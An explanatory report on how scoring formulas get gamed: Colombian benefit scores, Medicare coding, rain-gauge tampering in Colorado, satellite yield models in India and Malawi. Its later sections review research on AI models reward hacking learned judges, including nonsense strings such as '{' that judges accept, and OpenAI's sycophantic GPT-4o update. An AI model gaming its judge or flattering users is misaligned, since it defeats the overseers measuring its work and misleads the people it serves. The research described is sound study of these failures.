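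*Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) examined the records of about 18 million people. At first, many Colombians thought an interview was enough to qualify for benefits, and municipalities conducted unusually many interviews around the mayoral elections of 1994 and 1997. Some time after July 1997, the government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. In 1998, the number of people dropped sharply just above a score of 47, and the drop grew each year until the census ended in 2003. The officials, or people working with them, thus began exploiting the formula in less than a year and a half. The abstract of the published version (Camacho and Conover, 2011) also says that the drop was sudden and coincided with the formula's release.

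To see how people had changed the scores, the researchers recalculated them from the recorded answers. The results mostly matched the recorded scores, so people had generally altered the answers to make the software calculate a lower score. In one municipality, about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods had interviews recorded on the same day, and all scored 31. They had identical answers on schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor, coordinator and data entry clerk.

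Nationwide, about 415,000 people had suspiciously similar answers, and 97% of them scored below the cutoff of 47. Only about half of respondents scored below it in a 1993 national survey, when nobody had a reason to lie. Investigators who looked only for bunching just below the cutoff would have missed the 45,000 people with a score of 31, so they also need to look for repeated answers.

### Ruling out other causes

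Camacho and Conover tested whether the formula itself caused the sharp drop at the cutoff. They calculated the score for each of some 16 billion possible combinations of answers and found no drop at 47. A recession in 1999 had made many Colombians poorer, but that would have lowered scores generally. The drop also did not appear when the researchers applied the formula to household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, whose respondents had nothing to gain from a low score.

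A break at exactly 47 would not result from municipalities getting better at finding poor families, or from poorer places holding their interviews later. The mix of municipalities also did not become significantly poorer over time, and the number of interviews in richer and poorer neighbourhoods remained fairly steady.

The link to elections is harder to explain without misconduct. The drop at 47 was larger where the previous mayoral race had been closer, but only in the six months before an election. The closeness of the race made no difference in the preceding months or in the same months a year earlier. There was weaker evidence that the drop was smaller in places with more community organisations or newspaper readers, where officials may have feared exposure more.

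Camacho and Conover roughly estimated that about three million people had their scores changed, equal to a third of those who should have qualified. They put the cost at about 7% of the health and social security budget. They acknowledged that some of these people may have needed the help. Someone at the cutoff was not rich, and a family with a score of 48 could be as poor as one with 47.

The government started a second census in 2003 with new questions and a secret formula, and restricted interviews before elections in some municipalities. Camacho and Conover cite a later study that found individuals manipulating the second census despite the secrecy.

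### Why intermediaries did most of the gaming

In both countries, the people being scored did little to change their own scores. A Medicare Advantage member receives no payment for an extra diagnosis and may not know about it. Colombian households had more to gain, and there were stories of families hiding possessions or borrowing children for the interview. But 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods could not have coordinated their answers without help from someone in charge of the records.

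An insurer or a municipal office handles thousands of cases, so it can learn once how to change a score and reuse the method with little extra work. It also controls what goes into the record, as the European bank's loan officers did. Among the 20 most common conditions in Medicare Advantage, one more diagnosis is worth about $3,400 a year on average, which easily covers a nurse's time to read a chart. Few patients would read their own medical records to get a slightly better dental benefit. Estimates based on individuals' manipulation costs, like those from Nairobi, could therefore badly underestimate gaming where intermediaries enter the data.

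Colombian officials who invented answers ran different risks from Medicare Advantage insurers, because the officials were acting corruptly, while much of the insurers' extra coding is legal. An insurer can defend each diagnosis separately, even when its overall rate of diagnoses is implausible. Statistical comparisons of whole contracts detect such coding better than reviewing single records does.

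### What a public formula can reveal about an opaque one

Both formulas were public, so researchers could recalculate scores and trace money to individual inputs. With an opaque model, they could still look for scores bunched at a cutoff or compare scores with laboratory results, because neither test requires the formula, but it would be much harder to tell which input people had changed.

The Colombian case also hints at how much secrecy delays gaming. Municipal offices had the scoring software from the beginning and could presumably have entered invented families to work out the formula, but the jump appeared only after officials received an explanation of it. Perhaps a program that returns scores is much less useful for gaming than a description of how it works. But people also learned at about the same time that they needed a low score and not just an interview, which gave them a new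 motive, so the data can't separate the two explanations. The loan officers, who had a strong motive from the start, managed well enough by trial and error.

The success of V28 is a less certain guide to what would happen with a machine learning score. V28 mostly adds up separate weights, so removing angina removes the direct reward for recording it. A more complex model might still infer the diagnosis from prescriptions or test orders, and plans could then game those instead.

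Unlike many operators, Medicare also has a large group of people, those in traditional Medicare, whose records hardly anyone has a reason to inflate. MedPAC can use this group to measure how much private plans' scores have risen without a matching rise in illness. But the group is shrinking as a share of the programme. By 2025, 55% of eligible people had joined private plans, up from 37% in 2018. Some payment schemes in traditional Medicare now also reward doctors for recording more diagnoses.

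## Parametric insurance: court cases and field reports

Medicare plans and Colombian officials could raise payments because they filled in the records behind the scores. Parametric insurance is meant to remove that opportunity by using a measurement that the customer doesn't supply, such as rainfall or wind speed. The insurer and the customer agree on an index and a threshold in advance, and the insurer pays if the index crosses the threshold, regardless of what happened to the crop.

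### A payout that ignores the harvest

The US government backs several policies of this kind for farmers who grow grass and fodder. They use a map of grid cells about 17 miles across. Each cell has a rainfall index for each two-month period, and 100 means average rainfall for that cell and period. The farmer chooses which periods to insure and sets a trigger, usually between 70 and 90. Under the Federal Crop Insurance Corporation's *Rainfall Index Plan Common Policy, Basic Provisions* (2026), when the index is below the trigger, the payout is the amount of protection for the period multiplied by (trigger − index) ÷ trigger.

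Suppose a rancher has $90,000 of protection for April and May, with a trigger of 90. The insurer pays $1,000 for each point the index falls below 90. An index of 60 is a third below the trigger, so the insurer pays $30,000. If the index is 95, the insurer pays nothing.

Under insurance that covers lost harvests, a farmer can gain by neglecting, hiding or destroying a crop. The Colorado Sun describes a North Carolina couple and their associates who threw ice cubes into tomato fields, beat down the plants and photographed the result as hail damage. Their conspiracy took in $9 million. Under a rainfall policy, a rancher who ruined the grass would lose it without changing the index. Neglect would still save some work, but no more than it would without insurance. The policy also excludes land where the farmer hasn't followed good farming practices, although nobody inspects the crop before a payment,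 according to the USDA Risk Management Agency's *Summary Overview of Rainfall Index Insurance plan for Pasture, Rangeland, and Forage* (2024).

The drawback is basis risk, the chance that the payment won't match the loss. A storm can soak the nearest gauges and miss the farm. A rancher whose grass burns or drowns gets nothing if the two-month rainfall total is normal, while a neighbour with good grass may be paid. Farmers can also insure months when rain matters little to their grass, which makes the policy a bet on the weather, though the agency advises against this.

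Measuring each farm's harvest would reduce basis risk but would again reward farmers for neglecting their crops. An insurer that doesn't measure the harvest has to accept some wrong payments. It also has to worry about tampering with the instruments, since the most direct way left to increase a payout is to lower the recorded rainfall.

### Four gauges and a weighted average

For most of the programme's history, the index came from the Climate Prediction Center, part of the federal weather agency NOAA. The USDA Risk Management Agency's *Rainfall Index (RI) Pasture, Rangeland, and Forage (PRF) Technology* (2017) explains that each day the centre used at least the four reporting stations closest to the middle of a cell and gave nearer stations more weight. The method, called optimal interpolation, accounts for distance and for how rainfall at different places has varied together in the past.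 The index was therefore a statistical interpolation, not a learned model, and nobody had trained it to predict harvests. Lower rainfall readings gave a lower index, so there were no unusual inputs for a cheat to discover.

Suppose the four gauges have weights of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and all four places get their average rain. If somebody plugs the nearest gauge for the whole two months, the index falls from 100 to 60 and the rancher in the example collects $30,000. Plugging the two nearest gauges lowers the index to 30 and raises the payment to $60,000. The real weights change daily, depending on which stations report.

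Destroying the equipment is less useful to a cheat than making a gauge read too low. If one station stops reporting, the centre uses others. If the rainfall data stop arriving altogether, the current policy refunds the premium for that period and makes no payout.

### Cake pans and silicone

Patrick Esch and Ed Dean Jagers, who raised cattle near Springfield in southeastern Colorado, tampered with rain gauges between July 2016 and June 2017. According to *Two Southeastern Colorado Farmers Sentenced to Federal Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Colorado, Esch covered gauges with farm equipment, filled them with silicone, cut their wires or tipped over the buckets that collected the rain. Jagers usually laid a disc blade over the gauge at Lamar. Jagers's son and a farmhand who worked for Esch helped them. AgWeb's *Rain Robbers* reports at least 16 affected stations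 in Colorado and Kansas.

The farmhand died before his case could go to trial, but the *Indictment* against him (U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, 2023) gives dates and sums.

| Date in 2017 | Alleged event |
|---|---|
| 21 March | The farmhand punches a hole in the gauge at La Junta |
| 28 and 29 March | The group damages or covers gauges in four more towns |
| 5 April | Esch and the farmhand put silicone in the gauges at Walsh and La Junta |
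| 11 and 25 April | The farmhand cashes three cheques from Esch, worth $2,500 in all |
| 23 to 28 June | Esch and Jagers deposit insurance cheques worth about $3.08 million |

The manipulation cost little compared with the payout. AgWeb puts the damage to the gauges at $11,000, which the conspirators left the government to pay. Keeping the scheme secret cost more, because the farmhand later threatened to expose it. Esch paid his bail three times, for a total of $59,000, and also gave him cash.

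It isn't clear how long the ranchers took to find the trick. According to a prosecutor, Jagers said he had heard local talk of a bird getting into a gauge and lowering its readings. If so, an accident had already shown that the method worked. The farmhand said the tampering went back to at least 2010, about three years after the rainfall policies began. Prosecutors suspected earlier fraud too, but the time limit for bringing charges kept them from prosecuting it.

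### How the scheme came to light

National Weather Service staff saw storms on radar passing over stations that recorded no rain. Starting on New Year's Day 2017, technicians also kept finding cut wires, plugged funnels and, once, a cake pan. The service's local director told The Colorado Sun that it hadn't occurred to her or her staff that people were doing this on purpose.

The insurance records showed a motive. AgWeb reports that Colorado farmers claimed $8.52 million in 2017 on suspicious rain readings under the Annual Forage plan, and that about $3.54 million of this went to a small group in Baca County, where Springfield lies. Investigators from the Department of Agriculture (USDA) contacted the weather service early that year. Each agency had noticed something odd, but explaining it took both the weather service's repair tickets, which recorded the silicone, and the USDA's payout data.

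The payout data couldn't be used to identify the culprits either, because every farmer with a policy in an affected cell received money for the false drought, including those who knew nothing about it.

The warnings also didn't stop the payments. Technicians had been reporting damage for almost six months when the June cheques arrived. In slides from that August, the Risk Management Agency described the rainfall data as "conclusively presumed to be accurate" and said it doesn't modify the results. Such a firm rule protects farmers from an insurer who disputes every drought, but it may have made it harder to withhold money while someone investigated.

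### Prison and repayment

Both men pleaded guilty. Esch received two months in prison and Jagers six. Together they agreed to pay $3.1 million in restitution and $3.5 million to settle civil claims, chiefly under the False Claims Act. That law lets private whistleblowers share in what the government recovers, and the farmhand's estate received about $500,000, although he had damaged gauges himself.

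The payments came to a little over twice the $3.13 million in false claims. In purely financial terms, a penalty of that size makes such a scheme unprofitable on average if the chance of getting caught is above about 47%. Prison and disgrace presumably lower that threshold, but the ranchers went to prison only in early 2024, nearly seven years after depositing the cheques.

The damage also went beyond the insurance fund. 9NEWS reported that at least one gauge, at La Junta's airport, belonged to the Federal Aviation Administration. Forecasters use readings from airport stations to warn of flash floods.

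### Station checks since 2017

The Climate Prediction Center already had checks that might have caught false readings. According to the 2017 slides, it compared each station's reading with those from other stations in a box one degree across, and threw out the reading if it differed too much from more than half of them. It also compared readings with the long-term record for the place, and used radar to find false reports of zero rain, mostly from volunteer-run stations.

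These checks work best at catching a single broken gauge. If someone plugs several gauges in the same area, their readings match, and low readings are normal in a dry region with patchy storms. The centre also kept secret which stations it used each day, but this did little to help because the ranchers could tamper with the gauges in their part of the country.

Little seems to have changed in direct response to the fraud. The weather service discussed a fence around the Springfield station, but protecting hundreds of remote gauges would be impractical. In April 2026 the USDA Risk Management Agency (2026) announced a switch to rainfall data from another NOAA centre, the National Centers for Environmental Information. The agency's stated reasons were easier access, better support and the possibility of adding stations, and it did not mention tampering. The Annual Forage plan, which the ranchers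 had exploited, will switch last, for the 2028 crop year, according to the agency's *Rainfall Index* page.

More stations would help by reducing the weight of each one. In the earlier example, a gauge with a weight of 10% could lower a normal index only to 90, which would not trigger a payout. NCEI's *USDA Gridded Data* (2026) shows that the new centre issues a preliminary file for the previous month and a final one later, which leaves some time to correct errors. Public data should also make it easier for outsiders to notice a dry reading where a storm passed, though a cheat could use the same files to check how well the tampering had worked.

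The current policy allows the government to correct a published final index only if NOAA reports an error in writing, the agency's head approves the change, and less than a year has passed. Investigators who uncover tampering after that have to recover the money through the courts.

### India's satellite yield estimates

The closest case to a payout set by a machine learning model comes from India. Under the national crop insurance scheme, Pradhan Mantri Fasal Bima Yojana, insurers pay every insured grower of a crop in a village or group of villages if the average yield there falls below a threshold. Officials have traditionally measured yields with crop-cutting experiments, in which they pick fields at random, harvest a small plot in each and weigh the crop. They carry out more than a million of these experiments a year.

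In July 2023 the agriculture ministry introduced the Yield Estimation System based on Technology, or YES-TECH. Mahaur and Khurana (2026) describe how it works in *Implementation of Yield Estimation System based on Technology (YES-TECH) in Madhya Pradesh*, a study for the Centre for Science and Environment in New Delhi. Analysts first use satellite images to map where each crop is growing. They then combine measures such as the greenness of the plants with weather and soil data, and estimate the yield with one or more of five kinds of model.

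Madhya Pradesh uses two methods to estimate crop yields. For soybean and paddy, which farmers grow in the monsoon season, it relies mainly on machine learning. Developers fit a model to past seasons to find which combinations of satellite and weather readings went with high or low yields, then apply it to the current season. For winter wheat, a semi-physical model estimates how much sunlight the crop absorbed, how much plant matter it made from that light in the prevailing weather, and how much of this became grain. This model needs no record of past yields. Some other states use crop growth simulations that follow the plants day by day, but these need detailed soil data and many weather stations.

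Field agents check the inputs by recording crop height, foliage and soil moisture at marked points. Madhya Pradesh had 130,989 such points in August 2025, 41% of them for soybean. The state's science council produces the yield estimates, and a national remote sensing centre reviews them. Insurers also run their own models, and the council may consider the results after discussion. A higher yield estimate means smaller payouts, so insurers have a motive to push the estimates up and farmers have a motive to push them down.

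Madhya Pradesh gave YES-TECH 100% of the weight in claims from the start in 2023. Eight of the other states that use it give it 30% or 40% and base the rest on crop cutting.

### Complaints and satisfied farmers

Mahaur and Khurana spoke with about 50 farmers from 13 villages in the districts of Bhopal, Sehore and Vidisha, and with officials, insurers and the science council. They chose these districts because farmers there had demanded an end to YES-TECH. The interviews are therefore useful for identifying possible faults, but not for estimating how common dissatisfaction is across the state.

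Large soybean growers said their payouts had fallen. Several had harvested plants that looked healthy but had empty pods, and they doubted that a satellite could detect this. One complained that a herd of deer had just ruined the crops. Others no longer knew whom to ask about a claim because the local revenue official, the patwari, had stopped visiting their fields. District officials had also seen cases of empty pods. They knew little about the calculations and said that field checks were sometimes done mainly to meet targets.

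State officials replied that empty pods result from seed varieties or poor farm management. That may explain the empty pods, but it doesn't address whether the model detected them. The semi-physical approach has a known weakness in detecting damage when the leaves stay green, and a machine learning model that relies on greenness may well have the same weakness.

Small farmers viewed crop cutting less favorably. They said large landowners had used friendly ties with patwaris and politicians to get generous claims, while they themselves received little. District officials agreed that people had often reported falsely low yields, and mentioned payouts where there had been no loss. They also said some farmers overstated their yields to collect more from a separate scheme that compensates for low market prices.

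Some wheat and paddy farmers were satisfied with YES-TECH because the money arrived sooner. In Jabalpur, elsewhere in the state, paddy farmers received claim payments after several years without any. But Down To Earth (2026) interviewed a soybean farmer in Sehore who had heard nothing from his insurer a year after claiming for the 2025 monsoon season.

### How accurate are the estimates?

Mahaur and Khurana did not compare the estimates with independently measured harvests. The closest their study comes to an error rate is a statement by insurers' remote sensing teams that there was room for an error of 20% to 30%.

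An error of that size can change the payout a great deal because the payout depends on the gap between two yields. The formula is (threshold yield − actual yield) ÷ threshold yield × sum insured. In an example from the study, the threshold yield is 999 kilograms per hectare, the actual yield is 750 and the sum insured is 42,000 rupees, so the farmer receives about 10,468 rupees. The payout drops to 4,162 rupees if the model overestimates the actual yield by 20% and rises to 16,775 if it underestimates it by 20%.

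Down To Earth (2026) reported that, at a panel discussion of the study, an agriculture official from Maharashtra described a wide gap in some districts between the yields from crop cutting and those from YES-TECH. He called for independent analysis. The gap shows that at least one method is often wrong, but crop cutting is open to manipulation, so its yields can't be assumed correct.

Down To Earth also reported that monsoon-season payouts in the three districts fell 75%, from about 2.18 billion rupees in 2018 to 552 million in 2024, and that winter payouts fell 92%. These figures alone don't prove that the model overestimates yields, because they compare only two years, and weather, the amount of insured land and the choice of crops can also affect the total. State officials said that losses had been lighter since 2022, which farmers disputed. Mahaur and Khurana say the lower payouts began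 in 2021, before satellite estimates were used in claims.

Less cheating would also reduce claims, and past cheating can reduce them further. The threshold in the example is 90% of the average of the best five of the last seven years. One or two falsified years mostly drop out of that average, but repeated underreporting lowers it. In a second example, years of low recorded yields lower the threshold to 762 kilograms, and the same harvest of 750 kilograms then pays only about 678 rupees, a loss that falls equally on honest farmers in the area and those who cheated.

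Insurers and the science council offer this as the main explanation for the smaller claims, and Mahaur and Khurana accept it. But they also report that the machine learning model was trained on the same falsified records, which conflicts with this explanation. If the model underestimated the current yield in the same proportion as the old records, it would estimate the harvest at about 572 kilograms, and the payout would return to 10,468 rupees. The explanation works only if the new estimates are less distorted than the old records. That could happen if cheating was concentrated in certain villages. A model fitted to the whole state would predict fairly normal yields for those villages, while their thresholds stayed low.

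The study recommends better satellite data and field checks, training for district officials, clearer communication with farmers, and perhaps a temporary "ideal yield" to replace distorted thresholds. These proposals are sensible responses to the complaints, although farmers and insurers would probably disagree about what yield is ideal. The study also advises other states to move gradually towards giving YES-TECH 100% of the weight. This advice goes beyond the study's evidence, because nobody in it had measured how often the model was right. An independent team could measure this by harvesting randomly chosen plots after the model had made its estimates. Nobody would have a reason to falsify the results if they weren't used to settle claims.

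### The wrong maize in Malawi

A payout formula can also fail when nobody is trying to manipulate it. For the 2015 to 2016 farming season, Malawi bought drought cover from African Risk Capacity, an insurer set up by African governments. The premium was about $5 million, according to ActionAid's *The wrong model for resilience*. The payout depended on Africa RiskView, a model that uses satellite rainfall data and assumptions about local farming to estimate how many people a drought has affected.

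Malawi declared a national emergency over the drought in April 2016, and ActionAid put the number of people short of food at 6.7 million. But the model's estimate was too low to trigger any payout.

African Risk Capacity (2016) found that the satellite data agreed with rain gauges on the ground, and traced the error to the model's assumption that farmers grew a maize variety that takes 120 to 140 days to grow. Household surveys showed that many farmers had switched to a 90-day variety, and the rain had failed at a particularly bad time for it. With the correct variety, the model estimated that the drought had affected 2 million people. The insurer issued an amended policy and paid $8.1 million in January 2017, nine months after the emergency began. VOA reported that ActionAid called this "too little, too late".

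The rainfall readings were right, so checking them more carefully would not have prevented the mistake. In *Planned Improvements in Quality Assurance and Control to Africa RiskView* (2017), African Risk Capacity promised to test how strongly each assumption affects the result, and to introduce a checklist for national experts and an outside review committee for each country. Policies for southern and eastern Africa could also start later in the year, which gave countries more time to update their assumptions.

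Amending the policy corrected an obvious error, but it also changed the formula after both sides knew the outcome. An insurer owned by its customers and aid donors could afford to be generous. But if customers expected such revisions, they would have a reason to search for a mistaken assumption after every season without a payout, and to keep quiet about mistakes in their favour. Checking the assumptions before the season starts is safer. A later evaluation for the FCDO, Britain's foreign ministry, found that countries had signed policies after too little time had been spent adapting the model. The adaptation improved over two to three years, but many people in Malawi and Kenya still distrusted the results.

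## Experiments in which AI models are trained against learned judges

African Risk Capacity discovered the faulty assumption in its model only after a drought, but researchers who train an AI model against a learned judge can check during training whether quality is rising along with the score.

### When the score rises and quality falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured a problem that others had often noticed. Having people mark answers at every stage of training would have cost too much, so they instead used a large judge with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and treated its scores as true quality. They trained smaller judges, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to match the large judge's choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised answers against a small judge and scored the results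 with the large one.

The experiments optimised against the small judge using reinforcement learning, the usual way of training a model against a judge, and best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers to each question from an unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest score. With both methods, the small judge's score kept rising, while true quality rose at first and then fell.

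Gao and colleagues found simple formulas for this curve. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The change in true quality is then d(α − βd) for best-of-n and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning, where α reflects the early gain and β reflects how quickly it erodes. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, keeping the best of 147 answers gives d = 2 and raises quality by 1.00, the maximum for this judge. The best of 1,000 raises it by 0.95, and the best of 60,000 by only 0.66, although the small judge scores each of these higher than the last. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

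Larger judges had a smaller β, so they could withstand more optimisation. Judges fitted to more comparisons also did better, although judges fitted to fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The size of the trained model mattered less than one might expect, as true quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence with 1.2 billion parameters as with 6 billion. A KL penalty had the same effect on true quality as stopping training early, though the researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings.

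Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall in quality to answers unlike those the judge was trained on. If longer answers were usually better in its training data, for example, the judge may keep rewarding length well beyond the point where it helps. Random errors in the judge's scores can't explain the fall. If the score were true quality plus well-behaved noise, choosing high scorers would still raise quality, though by less than it raised the score.

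Their measure of true quality was itself a model's score, so it left out any errors that human markers would make. But the pattern seems to be general. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) credits Rafailov and colleagues with finding the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate judge.

### Small models and frozen judges

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used general language models as judges and asked them whether each answer was correct. The questions came from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems with known answers, so a program could measure true quality by comparing each answer with the right one.

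Wang trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. At the start they solved 33% and 61% of 200 problems kept out of training. The eight judges had between 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters and didn't change during training. Each judge received the problem and the proposed solution but not the right answer, and the reward depended on how strongly the judge favoured "Yes" over "No".

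In each training step, the model wrote eight answers to each of eight problems. The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each answer's reward with the average for the same problem. Wang used no KL penalty and trained for 150 to 250 steps.

The judges accepted some wrong answers even before training, so Wang measured how much worse they became. Wang used a threshold at which each judge initially accepted 80% of the correct answers. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the fooled fraction is the increase in that rate divided by the largest possible increase. A fooled fraction of 0 means the judge is no worse than at the start, and 1 means it accepts every wrong answer. Against the 3-billion judge, the false positive rate for the 0.5-billion model rose from 26.5% to about 86%, giving a fooled fraction of (86 − 26.5)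 ÷ (100 − 26.5), or about 0.8.

The table shows the results for the 0.5-billion model. "Halfway" is the point at which the fooled fraction reached 0.5.

| Judge | Share of answers accepted, start to step 150 | Accuracy at step 150 (33% at start) | Fooled fraction, steps 101–150 | Steps to halfway | Answers scored by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 68% to 100% | 9% | 0.98 | 19 | 1,200 |
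| Qwen, 3 billion | 57% to 91% | 25% | 0.82 | 26 | 1,700 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 47% to 58% | 33% | 0.37 | 192 (estimate) | 12,300 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 60% to 91% | 11% | 0.83 | 39 | 2,500 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 60% to 88% | 30% | 0.67 | 44 | 2,800 |
| OLMo, 1 billion | 62% to 100% | 2% | 0.99 | 19 | 1,200 |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 59% to 94% | 21% | 0.85 | 25 | 1,600 |

The judges accepted more answers, but average accuracy never rose by more than 4 percentage points in any of the 12 pairings of a model and a judge. Training therefore didn't produce the early gain in quality that Gao and colleagues had seen.

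To test whether the judges caused these results, Wang ran a control in which the program that had the correct answers set the reward. The 1.5-billion model gained 5.4 percentage points, so the same training could improve it when the rewards were correct. The 0.5-billion model gained 2.2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so its lack of progress under the judges is only weak evidence against them. Its losses are stronger evidence, because with correct rewards it still solved 32% of the problems after 150 steps, compared with 9% under the 1.5-billion judge. The control had only two runs for each model.

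Higher accuracy on the answers written during training did not necessarily mean that the models were learning. Under the 3-billion judge, the 0.5-billion model's accuracy on those answers rose from 24% to a peak of 39%. Developers draw training answers partly at random, to get some variety, so accuracy can rise just because a model gives its most probable answer more often. Wang checked four of the pairings where accuracy had risen and found that this was mostly what had happened, and that the most probable answer had not become noticeably more accurate.

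### From 1,200 answers to 12,000

The 192 steps for the 7-billion judge is a statistical estimate. Three of the four runs ended before the fooled fraction reached one half, and the other reached it after 119 steps, or about 7,600 answers. On average the fraction levelled off below one half, so some runs might never have reached it. The 0.5-billion model took about 900 answers to reach a fooled fraction of 0.3 against the 1.5-billion judge and about 3,200 against the 7-billion one. By this measure, the larger judge slowed reward hacking by a factor of about 3.5, compared with 10 when measured at one half.

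Wang's cost figures imply that a run of 200 steps used roughly an hour of one graphics processor's time, so 1,200 answers took only a few minutes.

The 0.5-billion model hardly had to search for wrong answers that the 1.5-billion judge would accept. In the first ten steps, 78% of its training answers were wrong, and at the start the judge accepted about 45% of its wrong answers. That works out to about 22 such answers among the 64 in a step.

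Most of the wrong answers that the judges accepted contained ordinary mistakes. Wang and an AI assistant read 220 accepted answers that the program had marked wrong. In 127 the plan was wrong, in 54 the first mistake was in the arithmetic, and in 28 the model had misread the question. A few of the rest were correct. One solution worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted it. Accepted wrong answers were usually shorter than rejected ones, so padding doesn't explain the judges' mistakes.

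The speed of reward hacking may depend more on the judge's own ability than on its lead over the trained model. Some researchers had expected it to depend on the lead, but one of Wang's comparisons contradicts this. The 3-billion judge had a larger lead over the 0.5-billion model than the 7-billion judge had over the 1.5-billion model, yet training against the 3-billion judge reached halfway 3.5 times sooner. However, 12 pairings were too few to separate the two explanations. Judge size alone is also a poor guide, because fooled fractions ranged from 0.37 to 0.85 among judges with 7 billion or 8 billion parameters, depending on the family.

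### Predicting the first exploited flaw

Judging is easier when the judge is given the right answer and only has to compare a response with it. Some judges still accept nonsense, such as a single "{" or the words "Thought process:". In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict, before training, which of these flaws a model would exploit first.

They predicted that the model would exploit the pattern with the highest exposure, meaning the expected number of rewarded answers containing that pattern in a training step of 256 answers. In one run, 2.13% of the model's answers claimed that its "advanced algorithms" had found the answer to be correct, and the judge accepted this claim on 61% of problems. The exposure was therefore 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61, or 3.3 rewarded answers. The judge accepted another empty claim, which mentioned unnamed theorems, on 90% of problems,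 but the model wrote it in only 0.59% of its answers, so its exposure was about 1.4. As predicted, the model exploited the first claim, starting at step 60.

Testing this idea required models that sometimes wrote answers with the patterns being studied. Lyu and colleagues studied 14 patterns, but only 19 of 174,760 answers from their original 1.5-billion-parameter model matched any of them. At that rate, 100 training steps would have included about three such answers.

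The researchers therefore seeded the patterns before the main training by briefly training the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they had replaced with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They made three starting models and rotated these percentages among the patterns, so that a pattern was common in one model and rare in another while the judge accepted it equally often. This let them separate the model's habits from the judge's flaws. But the patterns together replaced about a quarter of the examples, far more than one would expect in ordinary training data.

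### Twelve correct predictions

The study had 36 main runs with seven judges, and each run lasted 300 steps, or 76,800 answers. Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited when its share of wrong but accepted test answers had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two tests in a row. This happened in 12 runs, and in all 12 the first pattern exploited had the highest exposure. It was the pattern the judge accepted most often in only 6 of those runs, and the pattern the model wrote most often in only 2.

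The 12 runs are not fully independent, because they began from only three starting models. Acceptance alone also did fairly well at separating patterns that were exploited at some point from those that weren't. In the 24 core runs, it ranked a random exploited pattern above a random unexploited one 93.7% of the time, compared with 97.4% for exposure. Exposure's main advantage is predicting which of several weaknesses models exploit first.

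Six further runs provide stronger evidence. The researchers seeded two patterns, which made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and chose them so that exposure and one of its two factors gave different predictions. They recorded their predictions before training. The predictions based on exposure were correct in all six runs, both for the pattern and for the range of steps. Exploitation started after 40 to 60 steps, or about 10,000 to 15,000 answers.

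In the main runs, models received between 234 and 804 rewards for a pattern before they began to exploit it. Doubling the exposure roughly halved the number of steps needed, as one would expect if a model needs a fairly fixed number of rewards to form a habit.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor predictor of whether models would exploit it. One judge, trained specially to check answers, was 97.9% accurate, compared with 93.3% for the model it was built from. Yet models exploited the specially trained judge in all three runs on hard problems and the original in only one. The extra training had raised the share of problems on which the judge accepted "{" as an answer from 13% to 63%. The smallest judge, with 0.5 billion parameters, accepted each of the patterns on at most 0.4% of problems, and models did not exploit it in any run.

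### Hard problems and unseeded models

Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 21 seeded runs on hard problems and in none of the 12 on easy ones. The original model had solved the hard problems once or twice in eight attempts, and the easy ones five to seven times. GRPO rewards an answer for scoring higher than the others in its group. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about two thirds of answers to easy problems, so an accepted trick scored only slightly above average. They accepted about a fifth of answers to hard problems, where an accepted trick moved the model about 2.6 times as strongly as on easy ones. The two sets of problems also came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation.

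Three control runs used unseeded models on hard problems, against one of the most vulnerable judges. None showed any exploitation in 300 steps, while all three matching seeded runs did.

The controls were too short to show that unseeded models are safe. The original model would have to give more than 2 million answers, or about 28 full runs, to produce 234 patterned ones, even if the judge accepted all 234. Training makes a rewarded pattern more common, so the real number would probably be lower, but still far beyond the length of these runs.

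### Blocking one flaw

Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs, each with a rule that always rejected one pattern. In two of them, the rule blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often. The model still exploited the same pattern first as it had before, because it had rarely written the blocked one.

In the other two runs, the researchers blocked the pattern that the model had first exploited, and the model exploited another instead. Blocking it delayed the model by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other, or about 2,600 and 5,100 answers. PTE candidates likewise switched to new templates when Pearson's software began to catch the old ones.

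In three of the four runs, exposure predicted the first pattern the model exploited. In the fourth, the judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time, compared with 26% for the starting model's answers overall. Using that pattern therefore gave the model almost no advantage, and it exploited a different one. A refined score that subtracts the overall acceptance rate ranked the exploited pattern higher in that run, but still not first.

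Exposure at the start also doesn't predict what happens later. When one pattern fills most of a model's answers, another that the judge accepts more often can replace it. In one run, the model began to exploit "{" at step 40 and "Thought process:" at step 50, and by the end "Thought process:" had replaced "{".

### The overly agreeable GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

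The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said it believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited the flattery. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so rewarding their approval can also reward flattery. The update had also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so how much the ratings contributed is unknown.

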